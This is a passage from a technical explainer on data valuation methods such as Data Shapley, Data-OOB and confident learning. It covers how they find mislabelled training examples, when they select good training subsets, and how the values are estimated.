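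Redundant examples have values near zero. If ten examples are identical and the model needs only one of them, each comes first in a tenth of the random orders and gets a tenth of the credit. Removing one does no harm, but removing all ten does. A cutoff removes all or none of them because their values are equal. The values are worth recomputing after a large removal.

Low values can also reflect the choice of model, since an example that harms one model may well help another. Ghorbani and Zou used different kinds of model to rank the 22 centres for ten cancers. The average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests, and 0.32 between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

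### Detectors that don't use Shapley values

Several methods need less compute than Data Shapley and measure more directly whether a label disagrees with a model's prediction. The simplest ranks examples by their loss. A refinement uses the logit margin, the model's raw score for the most likely other label minus its raw score for the recorded one. Averaging over all of training helps, because a model tends to learn the general pattern before it memorises individual errors.

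Self-influence is an estimate of how much giving a training example more weight would reduce the loss on that same example. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), it tends to be high for mislabelled examples because the model has to adjust to fit them with little support from the rest of the data. The same is true of rare examples with correct labels.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a now-standard method for finding mislabelled examples. The developer gets a prediction for each example from a model trained on other examples. Suppose photographs labelled "dog" get an average probability of 0.7 for "dog". That average is the threshold, so a photograph labelled "cat" that gets 0.75 for "dog" counts as a probable error. The method assumes that the chance of each mix-up depends only on the true class. Raters' bias towards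 longer responses breaks this assumption, because the chance of a wrong preference then depends on the lengths of the two responses.

Data-OOB trains many models, each on a random sample of the training set drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. An example's score is how often the models that didn't train on it predict its recorded label. Unlike Data Shapley, this requires no reference set, and one set of models scores all the examples.

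### Comparisons on planted errors

In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven methods for scoring training examples. Their main tests used logistic regression on 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, with 5 to 20% of the labels flipped. They split each method's scores into two clusters and flagged the examples in the lower one as mislabelled. Data-OOB was the best detector on most datasets and at most error rates. On a particle physics dataset with 20% wrong labels, it had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the runner-up, a nearest-neighbour version of Data Shapley, and 0.29 for random scores. Ordinary Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were less accurate than the best methods but clearly better than random, unlike leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf.

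Kwon and Zou, two of the benchmark's four authors, also invented Data-OOB, though Zou co-invented Data Shapley too. Data Banzhaf may have done poorly partly because Jiang and colleagues allowed it only 1,000 trained models, whereas Data Shapley by default used at least 300 random orders, each with up to 1,000 training runs.

*KAIROS* (2025) and *LossVal* (2024), which each propose a rival method, also report that Data-OOB is good at finding wrong labels and less good at finding corrupted inputs. *LossVal* further reports that Data-OOB struggles with numerical targets, which are closer to star ratings than class labels are.

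Data Shapley was better than Data-OOB at identifying helpful examples. When Jiang and colleagues removed the highest-valued examples first, accuracy fell fastest with the Shapley methods and one other method. With Data-OOB, accuracy often fell more slowly than when examples were removed at random. This makes sense, because a model can easily predict the label of a redundant example, which therefore gets a high Data-OOB score even though it contributes little.

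### Comparisons on real errors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested the low-compute detectors on both planted and real errors. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so each percentage below is both its precision and its recall. The first column is for planted errors in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with some labels changed at random. The other columns are for real errors in CIFAR-10N, which has crowd workers' labels for the same photographs, and in large collections of clothing and food pictures.

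| Method | CIFAR-10, planted | CIFAR-10N | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, averaged over training | 93% | 77% | 72% | 65% |
| Loss at the end of training | 91% | 66% | 68% | 56% |
| Confident learning, one version | 91% | 63% | 62% | 55% |
| Random inspection | 20% | 9% | 38% | 19% |

The methods perform almost equally on planted errors, and all do worse on real ones. One reason is that people make mistakes on confusing examples. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that the losses of real errors overlap more with those of correct labels than planted errors' losses do. Data Shapley was not part of this comparison, so it is unclear whether it would have beaten a simple logit margin. Data Shapley's F1 score of 0.41 in Kwon and Zou's tests came from much smaller datasets and simpler models.

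Detectors are often compared by AUC, the probability that a random wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a random correct one. A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because correct labels usually far outnumber wrong ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), confident learning had an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98 on two sets of food photographs, but 20% to 54% of the labels it flagged were correct.

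Confident learning can also miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a review of 40,000 scanned documents in which 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, run with eleven models, estimated an error rate of 2 to 6%, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every document where the model disagreed with the label found 24 to 38% of them, but about half or more of those flags were false alarms.

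*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) finds mislabelled examples using a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each input before making a prediction. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and flags an example if the other class's distribution matches it more than twice as well as that of its labelled class. On chest X-rays with 5% planted errors, it had a recall of 85% and a precision of 84%, compared with 42% and 94% for confident learning. On a set of only 546 breast scans, both methods missed more than 90% of the errors when used with pretrained networks.

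The embedding detector's higher recall was worth the extra false alarms. With 10% planted errors in the X-rays, removing the examples it flagged and retraining reduced mistakes on clean test data by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% when removing those flagged by confident learning.

### Finding errors and improving the model

The best method for detecting mislabelled examples isn't always the best for choosing which labels to fix first. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for $k$-Nearest Neighbors Classification* compares two performance measures for a classifier that takes a vote among the five most similar training examples. The soft measure is the share of the five with the right label, and the hard measure is 1 if the majority is right and 0 otherwise. If one of the five is mislabelled and the other four are correct, the soft measure falls from 1 to 0.8, but the hard measure stays at 1.

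Soft Shapley values were therefore better at finding planted errors. With 5% of labels flipped, their F1 score averaged 0.34 over eleven datasets, compared with 0.30 for influence functions, 0.21 for hard Shapley values and 0.16 for hard Banzhaf values. Yet flipping the labels with the lowest soft values often left accuracy unchanged at first, because the neighbours had already outvoted those errors. Flipping the labels with the lowest hard Banzhaf values raised accuracy much more, even though many of those labels weren't planted errors. Some of that gain may be illusory if, as the set-up suggests, the same test set was used both to compute the values and to measure accuracy. But a developer who can recheck only a thousand labels would be wrong to use those checks on errors that make no difference to the model.

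## When Shapley values select good training data and when they do no better than chance

Finding the wrong labels among 10,000 is a different task from choosing a good training set, where a developer can train on only, say, 500 examples and wants the 500 that produce the best model. Formally, this second task is to find the subset S of size k with the highest utility v(S). Trying every subset is impossible, since there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose even 20 examples out of 200.

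The usual shortcut for selecting training data is to keep the k examples with the highest Shapley values. This picks the k examples whose values have the largest sum, and assumes that a larger sum means a better model. The values have to be much more informative for this than for finding errors, which only requires the wrong labels to rank near the bottom. A developer choosing 500 examples also needs the correctly labelled ones to be in the right order, and has to avoid picking redundant examples.

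A method can be good at finding flipped labels but poor at identifying examples whose removal lowers accuracy, as Data-OOB was in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues. Another score, the average marginal effect, was among the best there at identifying such examples, but did no better than random scores at finding flipped labels.

Even when removing the top-valued examples lowers accuracy sharply, as Ghorbani and Zou found, that is weak evidence that those examples make a good small training set. Removing a whole group of near-identical examples can cause such a drop, but keeping the whole group in a small training set wastes most of the places they take up.

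### Two worlds with the same values

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether Data Shapley selects better training sets than chance. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* offers an explanation. Zou, Kwon and Jia, who had each helped develop the methods described above, are among its co-authors.

The example has three data owners and a reference set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. A model gets a reference example right if it has trained on data from the same source. In the first case, each owner has data from a different source. In the second, owners 1 and 2 each have data from both A and B, and owner 3 has data from C.

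| Owners whose data the model trains on | Accuracy, first world | Accuracy, second world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both worlds. In the second world, owner 1 adds 2/3 if it comes before owner 2 in the random order and nothing if it comes after. The two orders are equally likely, so owner 1 adds 1/3 on average. Owner 3 always adds 1/3.

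Suppose a developer can afford data from only two owners. Any pair will do in the first world, but in the second the pair should include owner 3. The three values are all equal, so the developer can only pick a pair at random, and in the second world will pick the worst pair, owners 1 and 2, a third of the time. A cleverer rule for using the values wouldn't help, because the three values are the same in both worlds.

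### Why the values alone can't settle a comparison

If the utility of the empty set is zero, a utility function for n examples consists of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty subset. The Shapley formula turns these into n values, one for each example. With 20 examples, it reduces 1,048,575 numbers to 20, so many different utility functions give the same Shapley values.

We can also turn one such function into another by taking any group of two or more examples and adding a fixed amount to the utility of every subset that contains exactly one member of the group. This doesn't change any Shapley value. For example, the second world above is the first world with 1/3 added to the utility of every subset that contains exactly one of owners 1 and 2. For any two different subsets, we can choose the group and the amount to make either one better, provided that neither is the empty set or the full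 training set.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves that, in the worst case, a rule that uses only Shapley values to judge whether subset S₁ is worse than subset S₂ does no better than a coin flip. If two utility functions have the same Shapley values, the rule answers "worse" with the same probability h for both. If S₁ is worse under only one of them, the rule is right with probability h for that one and 1 − h for the other. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for a coin flip. The theorem also covers leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf, so switching to one of those semivalues doesn't solve the problem.

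The argument is sound, but it rests on two demanding premises. One is that the rule must work for every possible utility function, including those that no learning algorithm would produce. The general proof allows accuracies above 100%, though the example with three owners doesn't need them.

The other premise is that the developer knows only the values. A developer who has estimated them by training on thousands of subsets also knows how well each subset performed, and can compare two candidate subsets directly by training on each. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception, because exact formulas give their Shapley values without evaluating any subsets. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often selection by Shapley value fails in practice.

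### When the highest values do mark the best subset

The same researchers also prove that Shapley values select an optimal subset under one condition. Suppose that k of the training examples are clean and the rest are bad. The condition is that, for any clean example, any bad example and any subset containing neither, adding the clean example to the subset gives a utility at least as high as adding the bad one. The clean examples then have the k highest Shapley values, and no other subset of size k has a higher utility.

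The proof first shows that no bad example can have a higher Shapley value than a clean one. The difference between two examples' Shapley values is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of the differences in utility from adding one or the other to the same subset, and under the premise none of these differences favours the bad example. The second step replaces the bad examples in any other subset of size k with clean ones, one at a time. The utility never falls and the process ends with the clean set, so no other subset of that size has higher utility.

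The earlier training set has two correct examples, a and b, and one mislabelled example, c. It meets the premise because a and b each give higher accuracy than c, both alone and when added to the other correct example. Examples a and b have the two highest values and are also the best pair.

The premise can fail with real label noise. If it had held for the chest X-rays described earlier, no mislabelled image would have had a higher value than a correctly labelled one, but 22 of the 100 highest-valued images had wrong labels. Although estimation errors may explain some of these cases, some of the images may really have helped the model, as Tang and colleagues suggested.

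*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* supports the premise with Kwon and Zou's finding that mislabelled examples make lower marginal contributions. That finding is about averages, but the premise has to hold for every subset. In human feedback, a reversed choice between two nearly equal answers may do almost no harm, and a correct comparison that duplicates others adds nothing. Replacing the reversed choice with the duplicate could even make the model slightly worse because of randomness in training.

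The result also applies to only one subset size. If 9,000 of 10,000 comparisons are clean and the premise holds, the 9,000 with the highest values are the best 9,000 to keep. The result doesn't help a developer who wants to keep 500, because the premise doesn't imply that any clean example is better than another.

### A points system

For the ranking to be optimal at every size, a stronger condition is enough. Give each example i a fixed number of points, w_i, and suppose that performance depends only on the total and never falls as the total rises:

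v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ w_i)

The sum runs over the examples in S, w₀ is a constant and f is an increasing function. A utility function of this form is called monotonically transformed modular. Because f can flatten out, the utility can have diminishing returns as the training set grows, but an example's points can't depend on which other examples are present.

The second world breaks this rule. Owner 1's data alone gives a better model than owner 3's, so owner 1 must have more points. But owner 2's data works better with owner 3's than with owner 1's, so owner 3 must have more points, which is a contradiction.

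Kernel classifiers follow the rule when they are tested on a single reference example with a yes-or-no label. Each training example adds weight to its own label, by an amount that depends on its similarity to the reference example, and the classifier predicts the label with more total weight. A training example's points are the weight it adds, counted as positive if its label matches the reference example's and negative if not. With a whole reference set, each training example has different points for each reference example, so a single points system generally won't fit the average accuracy.

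### Results on clean and noisy data

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* tests how noise affects selection by flipping different shares of the labels in training sets of 200 examples, then training logistic regressions on the highest-valued examples. At each subset size, it compares the result with results from 50,000 random subsets.

When no labels were flipped, the subsets chosen by Data Shapley did slightly better or worse than the average of the 50,000 random subsets, and much worse than the best one. When many labels were flipped, they matched or beat the best random subset. A small neural network gave similar results. The researchers measured accuracy on the same 2,000 reference examples they had used to compute the values, so the advantage might be smaller on new data.

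When 30% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, about 30% of the labels in a random subset will be wrong too, so a developer can gain a lot just by avoiding errors. When all the labels are right, the gains have to come from finding examples that work well together, and a single score per example doesn't contain that information.

The researchers also propose a way to predict whether Data Shapley will select good training data. A developer fits a points system to the utility scores already collected while estimating the Shapley values, then checks how accurately it predicts the utility of other subsets. They tried this on 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half of the labels flipped. The better the fit, the closer the chosen subset came to the best one found. When the fit was poor, the quality of the chosen subset varied widely. They caution that the measure is less reliable for comparing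 datasets from different domains.

### How overlap limits selection

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, relate the quality of the selected subset to a measure of overlap called curvature. To compute the curvature c, they divide the value each example adds to all the others by its value alone, then subtract the smallest of these ratios from 1. The curvature is 0 if every example adds as much value to the others as it has alone, and 1 if at least one example adds nothing to the others.

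They prove that the k examples with the highest values reach at least (1 − c)² of the best utility any k examples can reach, where c is the curvature. One factor of 1 − c arises because an example's value can be as low as 1 − c times the utility it achieves alone. The other arises because the chosen examples may overlap. The guarantee is 81% of the best utility when the curvature is 0.1, 25% when it is 0.5, and nothing when it is 1. In the example with three owners, the curvature is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, though the Shapley values are the same in both.

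The guarantee is of little use for noisy human feedback because it assumes that adding an example never lowers performance, and harmful labels do lower it. Because c depends on the smallest ratio, one fully redundant example reduces the guarantee to zero. Chi and colleagues recommend using the guarantee to explain failures rather than to predict success.

Their experiments used training sets of only 20 examples, so they could compute the best possible order for adding examples and compare it with the orders from nine methods, one of which was random. They scored each order by its test accuracy, averaged over all subset sizes. Across eight datasets, the best method on each fell short of the optimum by 8 to 24%. Data Shapley was the best method on three datasets, and random order was the best on one.

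Chi and colleagues also increased the overlap by moving each example's features towards the average of its class. Average accuracy with Data Shapley fell from 0.738 to 0.595, and Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf had similar drops. This change may also have removed useful information, so overlap may not explain the whole drop.

As an alternative, they propose choosing examples by coverage. Their method links each training example to nearby reference examples with the same label, then repeatedly picks the example with the most links to reference examples not yet covered. They adapted it to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model averaged 63.9% on three benchmarks, only about one percentage point above the 62.8% for a random choice, even though the method was designed for selection.

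### Keeping a separate value for each reference example

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) agree that Shapley values are uninformative for arbitrary utility functions, but argue that the utility functions in machine learning aren't arbitrary. They think the problem is that accuracy combines many separate abilities. Shapley values are additive, so a training example's value for accuracy is the average of its values for predicting each reference example correctly. This average hides which reference examples the training example helps with.

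In the second world, the separate values show what the average conceals:

| Owner | Value for source A | Value for source B | Value for source C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Tian and colleagues assume that, for any one reference example, adding a given training example to a subset either never turns a right prediction into a wrong one or never turns a wrong prediction into a right one. Under this assumption, subsets that give a right prediction have a higher average sum of values than subsets that give a wrong one. A suitable cutoff on the sum can therefore separate most of the first group from most of the second.

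In a test of the assumption using logistic regression on a dataset called Wind, the median training example violated it in 0.025% of its marginal contributions, and the worst one did so in 0.16%. These rates understate the problem, because most contributions to a single prediction are zero and can't violate the assumption. But with 200 training examples, the average net contribution to a prediction that ends up right is 0.5%, or 20 times the median violation rate, so the assumption still seems reasonable for this model.

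Their selection method, NASH, adds up the chosen examples' values separately for each reference example. If s_v is the sum for reference example v, NASH looks for the subset that maximises

Σ_v [1 − exp(−λ s_v)]

where λ is a positive constant that the developer sets. (Tian and colleagues leave out the 1, which doesn't affect the choice.) Each term rises steeply at first and then flattens, so further help with a reference example that already has a high sum counts for little.

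With λ = 2, a sum of 1/2 scores 0.632 and a sum of 1 scores 0.865. Owners 1 and 2 together have sums of 1, 1 and 0 for the three sources, for a total score of 1.73. Owners 1 and 3 have sums of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for a total of 2.13. NASH therefore chooses a pair that includes owner 3. Without the curve, both pairs would total 2. For the same reason, a duplicate adds less once NASH has picked the first copy, because it helps only with reference examples whose sums are already higher.

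NASH builds its subset greedily, at each step adding the example that raises the total most. It needs no extra training runs, since measuring accuracy already involves checking each reference example. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples with 5,000 reference examples took 53 seconds once the values had been computed.

Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on three small datasets and with language models on three text tasks. They fine-tuned BERT to classify movie reviews and to detect paraphrases, and Llama-2-7B to detect whether one sentence followed from another. NASH beat random selection and Data Shapley at every subset size in all six tests. On the text tasks, it also beat influence functions and two other gradient-based or feature-based scores. The paper plots these gains but doesn't report the numbers.

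On the original labels, plain Data Shapley was sometimes no better than random selection. It did fairly well on two of the text tasks, which Tian and colleagues attribute to uneven quality in the data. When they flipped up to 30% of the training labels, its advantage over random selection grew with the share of flipped labels, as in the earlier experiments, but NASH still outperformed it.

As in the earlier experiments, Tian and colleagues scored the subsets on the same reference examples they had used to compute the values. This may favour NASH in particular, because it fits its choices to individual reference examples and not just to their average. NASH may also be more sensitive to errors in the reference set. The formula gives the most weight to reference examples with the lowest sums, and a mislabelled reference example is likely to have a low sum because correct training examples reduce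 it. NASH could then favour training examples that share the error. Tian and colleagues added noise only to the training labels, so their results don't show how serious this problem is.

### Removing the worst or keeping the best

These results support using Data Shapley to remove a small share of a noisy dataset much more strongly than they support using it to pick a small share to keep. If 5% of 10,000 comparisons have harmful labels, a developer who removes the lowest-valued 500 is close to the case the positive theorem covers. In a clean dataset, though, the lowest-valued 500 may be no worse than any other 500.

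A developer who keeps only the 500 highest-valued comparisons is mostly choosing among correct ones. The top of the ranking may contain many similar comparisons about common requests and few about rare ones. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for $k$-Nearest Neighbors Classification* illustrates a different problem that can arise after switching to Data Banzhaf. In its example, a reference example has so many correctly labelled neighbours that no single one is needed, so each has a Banzhaf value near zero. A developer who keeps only high-valued examples could lose them all.

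For small selections, NASH or a coverage method is a better starting point than a single ranking. If the developer uses a single ranking, how it weights subsets of different sizes matters. Tian and colleagues found that values based mainly on small subsets tended to do well when the researchers kept only a small share of the data, and fell behind when they kept more.

A subset chosen by Shapley value should be compared with a random subset of the same size. Chi and colleagues ranked the examples in training sets of 500 and averaged test accuracy over all subset sizes. Random order came second on three of the eight datasets, ahead of Data Shapley each time.

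## Estimating the values by repeated training and with nearest neighbours

To calculate Data Shapley values exactly, a developer has to train a model on every subset of the training set. A set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, so 14 examples require 16,384 models, and for 1,000 examples the number of models has 302 digits. Developers instead estimate the values from a sample of subsets, or replace the model with one simple enough that the values can be calculated with an exact formula.

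### Sampling random orders

Ghorbani and Zou introduced the usual way of estimating the values, called truncated Monte Carlo. It relies on the fact that an example's Shapley value is its average effect when a developer adds the training examples in random order:

1. Train a model on the full training set and record its performance, v(D).
2. Put the training examples in a random order.
3. Starting with no data, add the examples one at a time. Retrain the model after each addition, and record the change in performance as that example's marginal contribution.
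4. Stop when performance comes within a chosen tolerance of v(D), and record a contribution of zero for every example still to come.
5. Repeat with new random orders until the average contribution of each example settles down. These averages are the estimated values.

The earlier training set has two correct examples, a and b, and a mislabelled one, c. In the order a, c, b, accuracy goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.8, so c's contribution is −0.1. In the order a, b, c, accuracy reaches 0.8 after two examples, which equals the accuracy with all three, so the developer stops and records zero for c. Over the six possible orders, c contributes −0.1 four times and zero twice, so its exact value is the average, −0.067.

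Stopping early saves time and loses little, because adding one more example to a large training set usually barely changes the model's performance. The reference set is also too small to measure such small changes. Ghorbani and Zou suggest setting the tolerance by drawing new reference sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the same model's performance varies across them. For a model that is right 80% of the time on 1,000 reference examples, the standard deviation of its accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points.

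The estimates are right on average unless the orders are stopped early, which leaves out what an example does in larger subsets. When Ghorbani and Zou stopped every order after 25% of the examples, the ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders. This change is noticeable but may do little harm to the search for label errors, because early stopping shifts weight to smaller subsets, much as Beta Shapley does. Kwon and Zou found that wrong and correct labels are hard to tell apart in large subsets.

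A training run that scores well by chance can also end an order too soon. Once accuracy comes within the tolerance, every remaining example gets a zero for that order, even if the next run would have fallen outside the tolerance again. This is more likely when training improves accuracy only slightly. If a reward model's accuracy rises only from 50% to 65%, a tolerance of 1.5 points is a tenth of the gain.

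### The number of training runs

One complete order of 1,000 examples takes 1,000 training runs. Loizou and Tsoumakos (2025), in *Chunked Data Shapley*, estimate that the number of orders needed in practice is about three times the number of examples, or 3,000 here. The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues used at least 300 orders by default.

| Procedure for 1,000 examples | Training runs | Time at one second per run |
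|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 17 minutes |
| 300 complete orders | 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| 3,000 orders, each stopped after 250 examples | 750,000 | 8.7 days |
| 3,000 complete orders | 3,000,000 | 35 days |

The orders are independent, so a developer can spread them over many machines. But a second per run is realistic only for very simple models. If fine-tuning a small reward model took a minute, the 750,000 runs in the third row would take 521 days on one machine. Total training time also grows quickly with the size of the dataset. If the number of orders rises in proportion to the number of examples, doubling the dataset quadruples the number of runs and makes each one longer.

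Jia, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Scalability vs. Utility* that truncated Monte Carlo finished in a reasonable time on about 1,000 examples with logistic regression or a small neural network, but not on larger datasets or with deep networks.

### How accurate the estimates are

With too few orders, an example's estimate depends heavily on which other examples happened to come before it. The typical error is the standard deviation of the example's contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders. If the standard deviation is 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, the typical error is 0.001 after 100 orders and 0.0002 after 2,500.

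In the flower test described earlier, the average value was at most about 0.0008, so 100 orders would be far too few to rank the typical images, although the two mislabelled images with values of −0.0048 and −0.0040 would stand out. A developer who only wants to find the most harmful labels can stop much sooner than one who needs a reliable ranking of the whole dataset.

Random choices in training add to the error. Each accuracy measurement affects two contributions, so an unlucky run makes the example just added look worse and the next one look better. If accuracy on the same subset varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, roughly nine times the average value in the flower test. Averaging over many orders reduces this noise. Fixing the random seed makes the results repeatable but doesn't remove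 it.

More orders can't correct for an unrepresentative reference set. If it contains too few examples of some kind, every order repeats the same mistake.

It is also hard to know when to stop sampling. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the estimates every 100 samples and stops when they have changed by less than 5% on average, or after 5,000 samples. This rule can make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because another 100 samples change the average less as the total grows. After 2,500 samples, a typical change of 5% between checks corresponds to a sampling error of about 25%.

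Tests of truncated Monte Carlo have given mixed results. Ghorbani and Zou compared its estimates with exact values on artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples and found correlations of 0.984 to 0.995. But four examples have only 24 possible orders, so this is weak evidence about larger datasets. Yang and colleagues compared its estimates with those from a much longer Monte Carlo run, using five kinds of model and training sets of about 100 to 1,700 examples. The rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.88, even though they had left out values smaller than 0.001 as too noisy to rank. But they calculated a separate value for each reference example, and averages over a whole reference set would probably be more stable.

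### One gradient step per example

Ghorbani and Zou also proposed a cheaper method, G-Shapley, for models trained by gradient descent. It still goes through the examples in random orders but doesn't retrain the model after each addition. At the start of each order, the model's parameters θ are random. Each example then changes them by one gradient step:

θ_new = θ_old − α × (gradient of the loss on this example)

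Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An example's contribution is the change in performance after its step, and its value is the average contribution over many orderings of the examples. Because the model sees each example only once, Ghorbani and Zou used a higher learning rate than in normal training, choosing the one that gave the best model after a single pass.

One order of 1,000 examples now takes a single short training run instead of 1,000 full ones. But the developer still has to measure performance after every step. With 1,000 reference examples, that means a million predictions per order, which would be the largest part of the computation for a large reward model. A later section describes methods that estimate Shapley values from the gradients of a single training run.

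G-Shapley measures the immediate effect of one step, whereas retraining lets the model adjust to all the examples together. How closely the two agree depends on the model and the data. On artificial data, the correlation between G-Shapley and truncated Monte Carlo was 0.90 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.70 to 0.88 for a small neural network. It fell to 0.62 on the clothing pictures and 0.57 on the flowers, the two image sets with planted label errors. But the two methods can disagree about most of the ranking and still put the same wrong labels at the bottom, and G-Shapley found mislabelled examples about as well as truncated Monte Carlo and better than leave-one-out.

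### An exact formula for nearest neighbours

Developers can also avoid retraining by choosing a model that needs no training. According to *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020), Jia, Dao and colleagues followed their first paper on Shapley values with an exact algorithm for nearest-neighbour classifiers in 2019. A developer can use such a classifier as a stand-in for the real model.

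The developer first passes all the inputs through a fixed feature extractor, such as a pretrained network, which turns each one into a list of numbers. Inputs with similar lists count as neighbours. To predict the label of a reference example, the classifier looks at the K training examples nearest to it and lets them vote. The utility of a subset S is the share of votes for the correct label:

v(S) = (number of the K nearest examples in S with the correct label) / K

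If S has fewer than K examples, they all vote, but the formula still divides by K.

To calculate the values for one reference example, sort the N training examples from nearest (1) to farthest (N). Let m_i be 1 if example i has the same label as the reference example and 0 if not. When K is no larger than N, the Shapley values s_i are

s_N = m_N / N

s_i = s_(i+1) + (m_i − m_(i+1)) / K × min(K, i) / i

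The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards. The farthest example gets a vote only if fewer than K others are present. In a random order, the number of examples before it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1, so it gets a vote with probability K/N. Its vote is worth m_N/K, so its Shapley value is (K/N) × (m_N/K) = m_N/N.

The second line compares two adjacent examples in the sorted list. Swapping example i + 1 for example i changes the vote only if their labels differ and fewer than K nearer examples are present. The number of nearer examples present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so the chance that it is less than K is min(K, i)/i.

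Suppose there are four training examples and K is 2. The nearest, third-nearest and farthest examples have the same label as the reference example, and the second-nearest has a different label.

| Position | Match | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (farthest) | Yes | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.25 + (1 − 1)/2 × 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | No | 0.25 + (0 − 1)/2 × 2/2 | −0.25 |
| 1 (nearest) | Yes | −0.25 + (1 − 0)/2 × 1/1 | 0.25 |

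The values add up to 0.5, the utility of the full set, because one of the two nearest examples has the right label.

The developer repeats this for every reference example and averages the results, because a single mismatch doesn't mean that a label is wrong. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat, for example, mismatches every reference photograph of a dog. But it most affects the predictions for the reference photographs most similar to it, which should mostly show cats. If someone had labelled it "dog", it would mismatch most of them and get a low average value.

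Sorting the N training examples for each reference example takes on the order of N log N steps. With 10,000 training examples and 1,000 reference examples, the developer needs ten million distance calculations and 1,000 sorts, but no training runs. The formula requires labels that either match or don't, and the next section describes a version for pairs of rated conversations.

Leave-one-out values are just as easy to calculate for this classifier, but much less informative. Removing a training example can change the vote on a reference example only if it is one of that example's K nearest neighbours. With K = 5 and 1,000 reference examples, at most 5,000 training examples can have a value other than zero, so in a training set of 10,000, at least half would get zero whether or not their labels were right.

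### What the stand-in leaves out

The formula is exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but the developer wants to know which labels harm a different model. In Ghorbani and Zou's test on the UK Biobank centres, nearest-neighbour values often produced a different ranking from logistic regression values. For one of the ten cancers, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.17.

Yang and colleagues tested this problem more directly. Their method, described below, assumes that each prediction depends on a small group of training examples. They tried two ways of choosing that group for a neural network that classifies scientific papers using the citations between them. The estimated values had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those from a long Monte Carlo run when the group was chosen by following the citation links the network uses, but only 0.31 when it was chosen by a nearest-neighbour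 rule.

The values also depend on the feature extractor. Jia, Wu and colleagues point out that it has to be trained on other data, because wrong labels in the training set could otherwise shape the features. They tried five image networks as feature extractors on tasks such as choosing training images and found that which network they used made little difference. But all five had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they had probably learned similar features.

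The nearest-neighbour method may work less well on human feedback, because text features often capture the topic of a conversation better than the quality of the answers. Two replies to the same medical question may be close neighbours even if one is accurate and the other is dangerous. A reply correctly labelled "bad" could then get a low value because its neighbours are correctly labelled "good". Before relying on these values, a developer should check in a trusted sample that examples with similar features usually have similar labels.

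### Nearest neighbours against repeated training

Despite these limitations, the nearest-neighbour values did well when Jia and colleagues compared them with truncated Monte Carlo, G-Shapley and leave-one-out. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a deep network, computing them was several orders of magnitude faster than using the other methods for large training sets.

The nearest-neighbour values were also the best at finding errors in the clothing pictures, where the researchers had flipped 10% of the labels. All three Shapley methods beat leave-one-out. Part of the nearest-neighbour method's lead may come from better features rather than from exact values, because it used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods valued the data for a small convolutional network. Its good result on the particle physics data in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues suggests that it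 can also work on data other than images.

The methods were closer on other tasks. To adapt a digit classifier from one handwriting collection (MNIST) to another (USPS), Jia and colleagues removed every training example with a negative value. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 47.0% with the nearest-neighbour values and to 44.9% with truncated Monte Carlo, but fell to 29.4% with ordinary leave-one-out. In the opposite direction, the two Shapley methods were almost equal. When they removed low-valued examples from census data to shrink the training set, truncated Monte Carlo and G-Shapley did slightly better.

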